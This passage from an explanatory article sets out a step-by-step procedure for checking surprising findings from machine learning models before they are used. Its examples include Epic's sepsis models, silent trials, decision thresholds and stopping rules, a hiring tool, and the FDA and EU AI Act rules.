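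The developer should also train other kinds of models on the same data, because equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases and about which features matter. *Diverse Explanations from Data-driven and Domain-driven Perspectives for Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes four models trained on a standard breast cancer dataset. All four were accurate overall, but two misclassified the same patient, and the explanations for the other two models' correct predictions differed. If a surprising pattern appears in only one of several equally good models, it may come more from the choice of model than from the disease.

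The same paper proposes choosing, from a set of equally accurate models, one whose explanations fit physical laws and the needs of its users. This is sensible for routine work but would be a mistake when checking a surprising output, because the team would discard any model that contradicted the experts without finding out whether the model was right.

### Tracing the inputs of a sepsis model

In the fourth step, the expert and the developer find out who recorded each input and label, when, and why. A widely used sepsis prediction model shows how much this can reveal.

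Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model meant to identify patients before they developed sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and several independent evaluations later found that it performed poorly. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the patient's score.

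Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this with records of 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions. The strictest score counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can rise in sepsis.

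| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the doctor's first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, patients the model flagged were no more likely to have sepsis than other hospital patients. In about 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so an AUC of 0.62 includes many predictions that came too late to give the doctor new information. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) that the team suspects some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

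The fifth step is to run negative controls, like the beer test, and compare the model with a simple baseline. Kamran and colleagues built a baseline that left out doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs, nurses' assessments and earlier visits. Its AUC was 0.60 before patients met the criteria, almost as good as Epic's model, and 0.51 before the doctor's first order.

The baseline also shows that the reliance of Epic's model on doctors' orders probably explains only part of its decline. The baseline did not use the orders, yet its AUC fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder because there is less information about the patient. The scoring method may also have contributed. The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients with sepsis often reached the cut-off within hours, so they had fewer chances to get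 a high score. This does not change the practical conclusion that Epic's model was of no use at this hospital before doctors acted.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in settings with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. That could be true even if an alert repeats what one doctor already suspects, because it might still help a nurse or a second doctor act sooner. But that benefit is different from detecting sepsis before anyone has noticed it.

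### Whether the pattern survives the decision

In the sixth step, the expert asks what would happen to the pattern if people acted on it. This takes only a meeting, but it comes after the tracing because the expert needs to know where the inputs came from to answer. If doctors began to wait for an alert before ordering blood cultures and antibiotics, Epic's original model would lose some of the information that had made it look accurate. In the asthma case, acting on the pattern could have removed the care that may have produced it.

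The seventh step is to test the model on data that cannot share the suspected flaw, so the choice of data depends on the flaw. Images from a different scanner will help if the model is suspected of recognising a particular scanner. But if a sepsis model is suspected of following doctors' orders, data from a second hospital may have the same problem, because doctors there also order tests when they suspect sepsis. Michigan's predictions from before the first order were a better test.

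Results from several hospitals are still useful for showing how widely performance varies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside evaluations of Epic's first model reported AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of this range comes from differences in method, such as which predictions the researchers counted. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model could have found a published figure to support either choice.

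### Running the model without showing its output

The eighth step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but the staff making decisions cannot see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The developers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two separate silent datasets.

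A silent trial can also catch faults that tests on past records miss. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, gives the example of developers who leave patients out of their test data because of something nobody could have known when the prediction was made. For instance, they might exclude everyone who later turned out to have a different infection. The model would look better on the remaining patients, but in a silent trial it has to score everyone. A silent trial can also reveal broken connections to the hospital's data.

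The evidence on Epic's second sepsis model shows why each hospital needs its own trial. Epic released this version in November 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90, so the new model depends far less on doctors' suspicion than the old one seemed to.

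The averages hide differences that would matter to staff. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could therefore miss many more cases than expected or send far too many alerts. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had no usable score because the patient met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The model's 60% applies only to the cases it could score, so it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

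Staff would also have had many false alarms, since it took between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital that learns this during a silent trial can change how alerts work before its staff get used to dismissing them.

The best time for such a trial is before anyone depends on the model. Wong and colleagues say that testing both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals relied on them for care, so the second version was already sending alerts during the study. The model can help make its own prediction come true if an alert leads a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders help classify the patient as having sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations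 still used the first.

A silent trial does not solve every problem with labels. The definition of sepsis in this study required a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as healthy. To find such cases, someone would have to review the records of high-scoring patients without these orders. The asthma pattern would also pass a silent trial, because doctors would treat asthmatics as before. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as preparation for a randomised trial, which can show whether using the model improves patients' health.

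The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is. Michigan had 1,345 scorable sepsis cases in four months, so it could collect 100 in less than two weeks, whereas a team studying a rare kidney problem might need years. Hiding a correct warning can harm patients, so the team should decide in advance what evidence of benefit would end the trial early and whether anyone will watch for patients in immediate danger.

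### How confident to be before acting

After these tests, the team still has to decide whether it is confident enough to act. Suppose that acting on a finding brings a benefit B if the finding is real and does harm H if it is not, compared with carrying on as before. If p is the chance that the finding is real, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H ÷ (B + H)

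If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, so the invented finding that reached 72% after two good tests would fall short. With B at 100 and H at 400, acting on it would gain 72 and lose 112 on average, a net loss of 40. Passing another independent test, one that real findings pass 80% of the time and artefacts 50%, would raise the chance to just over 80%. Such a test is fairly weak, so a team this close to the threshold should usually look for another test before giving up on the finding.

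Different decisions need different thresholds. By the Pittsburgh project's estimates, sending an asthmatic home would have saved about $7,100. In the invented asthma example, it would raise the patient's risk of death by 15 percentage points if the physicians were right. If the hospital valued preventing a death at $5 million, H would be $750,000 and the threshold about 99%. By contrast, a 20% chance that a hurricane forecast is right is enough to justify a warning to prepare, if the warning does four times as much good when the forecast is right as it does harm when the forecast is wrong.

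These figures leave out the benefit lost when testing delays a real finding or rejects it by mistake. Suppose the team can run one more test, which 80% of real findings and 5% of artefacts pass, and the delay takes away some of the benefit. The table shows the average gain from each choice, ignoring the price of the test.

| Chance that the finding is real | Act now | Test first, if the delay costs 10 | Test first, if the delay costs 20 |
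|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | −40 | +46 | +40 |
| 92% | +60 | +65 | +57 |

At 72%, testing is clearly better than acting now or giving up. At 92%, testing first is slightly better if the loss from delay is 10 but slightly worse if it is 20. So an expert who always asks for one more test can also do harm. Estimates of B and H are often rough, and developers should not make them alone, because they rarely suffer the harm or see it happen.

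### Releasing the model narrowly

The ninth step is to release the model for one decision, in one place, with a written rule for when to stop using it. The rule should be based on outcomes that matter to the people affected, because a model can keep a high AUC while its use makes them worse off.

For example, a hospital might use a corrected pneumonia model to choose 200 patients to treat at home, and adopt the Pittsburgh physicians' target of a 1% death rate. It could decide in advance to stop at the sixth death. If the true rate is 1%, there is less than a 2% chance of stopping by mistake. If it is 4%, there is about an 81% chance of stopping before all 200 have gone home. A lower limit would catch an unsafe model more often but would also stop more safe ones. The hospital should follow asthmatics and other disputed groups separately, because a small group can do badly while the total looks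 normal.

Releasing the model gradually also makes it easier to withdraw. A stopping rule is of little use, though, unless someone is assigned to keep the count it relies on. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals look after clinical AI, found that researchers often recommend naming an owner for each model and planning how to retire it. But there is little direct evidence of how hospitals do this in practice.

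### A hiring tool that was meant to replace expert judgement

The procedure needs developers and experts to work together, which they may not want to do. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) describes a two-year study of the development of a hiring tool at a large international organisation. The original aim was to keep the recruitment experts out of the process so that the tool could find patterns free of their assumptions. As the developers and experts worked with the tool, both groups began to question how they had reached their own conclusions, and the developers alternately removed and restored the experts' knowledge. They ended up with a practice that relied on both the tool and that knowledge.

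*Hiring Algorithms*, an earlier paper by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), shows what the disagreements were like, apparently during the same project. The company received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee positions, and the tool compared applicants' results in computer games with those of the company's top performers. In a pilot, the developers found that the company's assessors tended to choose extraverts, while its top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The human resources (HR) managers took this as proof that the assessors were biased and repeated the finding at every final selection panel.

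The managers may have been right, but they accepted the surprising result too quickly. The group of top performers had only 40 people. The company had picked them using appraisal scores, which are also somebody's opinion, and all of them had already passed its selection process. The managers were worried about bias before the pilot began, so the result matched what they expected. They could have tested the claim by following new trainees to see whether the quieter ones did better.

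The same HR managers became doubtful when the tool contradicted the assessors on individual candidates. Some applicants with match scores of 92% had not received offers. One HR manager asked whether the tool worked, and the analytics manager asked whether the human assessment did. "It can be one or the other failing," the HR manager replied. They could not tell which from the scores, because the company did not know how well the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

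The company had also made a potentially helpful comparison unreliable. Recruiters had started using the algorithm at different times, one had used the wrong version for a week, and the HR team had changed the cut-off for programmes with few applicants. The company could have prevented this by keeping the tool unchanged for one recruitment season. It could then have let a small random share of low scorers continue, hidden all scores from the assessors, and compared how the people it hired performed a year later.

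Another warning took less effort to obtain. An applicant scored very low, opened a second account and then scored high. The HR team treated this as cheating and rejected him, but his second score also suggests that the games partly measured practice. The developers could have checked this by asking a few employees to play twice.

Both papers show how the two groups came to depend on each other, but not whether their combined method chose better employees. VU Amsterdam's *Collaborative AI*, from the same research group, advises involving experts in deciding what a model should predict, instead of asking them to trust it afterwards. It also warns that go-betweens can make communication harder. This fits the cancer case, where someone who understood both the laboratory work and the code was more likely to see the problem than two people who exchanged summaries.

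### Who does each step and who can block release

| Step | Who does it | Reason to block release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a testable statement and record predictions | Both | No possible result would count against the finding |
| 2. Freeze the model and data | Developer | Someone changed them after testing began |
| 3. Reproduce the result | A developer who did not build the model | The result does not recur |
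| 4. Trace the inputs and labels | Both | An input will be missing or have a different meaning in use |
| 5. Run negative controls and a baseline | Expert proposes controls, developer runs them | The model passes a test that it should fail, or adds nothing to the baseline |
| 6. Ask whether the pattern survives the decision | Expert | Acting on the pattern may remove its cause |
| 7. Test on data without the suspected flaw | Expert helps to choose the data, developer runs the test | The pattern disappears and nobody can explain why |
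| 8. Run a silent trial | Both | Live results fall below the agreed level |
| 9. Release narrowly | Expert decides on use, developer monitors the model | The count reaches the stopping rule |

The expert and the developer should both have to approve a release, because the developer may know that an input is unreliable and the expert may know that a decision would endanger patients. Disbelief is a good reason to start the procedure, but anyone who blocks a release should have to name the test that failed or is missing.

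If the two still disagree, someone with no stake in the result should decide. At the hiring company, the HR manager and the analytics manager were each defending their own team's work. Hospitals often already have a suitable body. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool in Britain's National Health Service that governance teams approved for a silent evaluation. Its developers then used the results to prepare a formal safety case, which sets out the risks and how the hospital will control them.

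Once the model is in use, stopping it should be easier than releasing it. Any member of staff who sees a dangerous pattern should be able to have it paused while someone investigates.

A hospital that buys a model can do most of these checks even if it can't inspect the code. Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's proprietary model using only its scores, the times of the doctors' orders and the patients' diagnoses. If a supplier won't provide dated scores or say what the inputs are, the hospital has a reason to block release at the fourth step.

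### What official rules require

The official rules cover parts of this procedure but leave much of it to the people who build and use the model. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, such as its data, inputs, outcome and accuracy. Because the guideline is a standard for the written report, a team could follow it completely and still describe a model that relies on doctors' suspicion, although a careful reader would be more likely to notice.

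In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that the research ethics board must determine whether a system meets this definition before a silent evaluation. The guide also lists checks for unequal errors between patient groups as a requirement at this stage. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes to a model authorised in advance by specifying the changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can therefore keep the model fixed during testing and still make the authorised changes later. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

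The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and medicine, to examine their training data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

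The Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, because the planted ChatGPT errors misled even physicians trained to evaluate such output critically.
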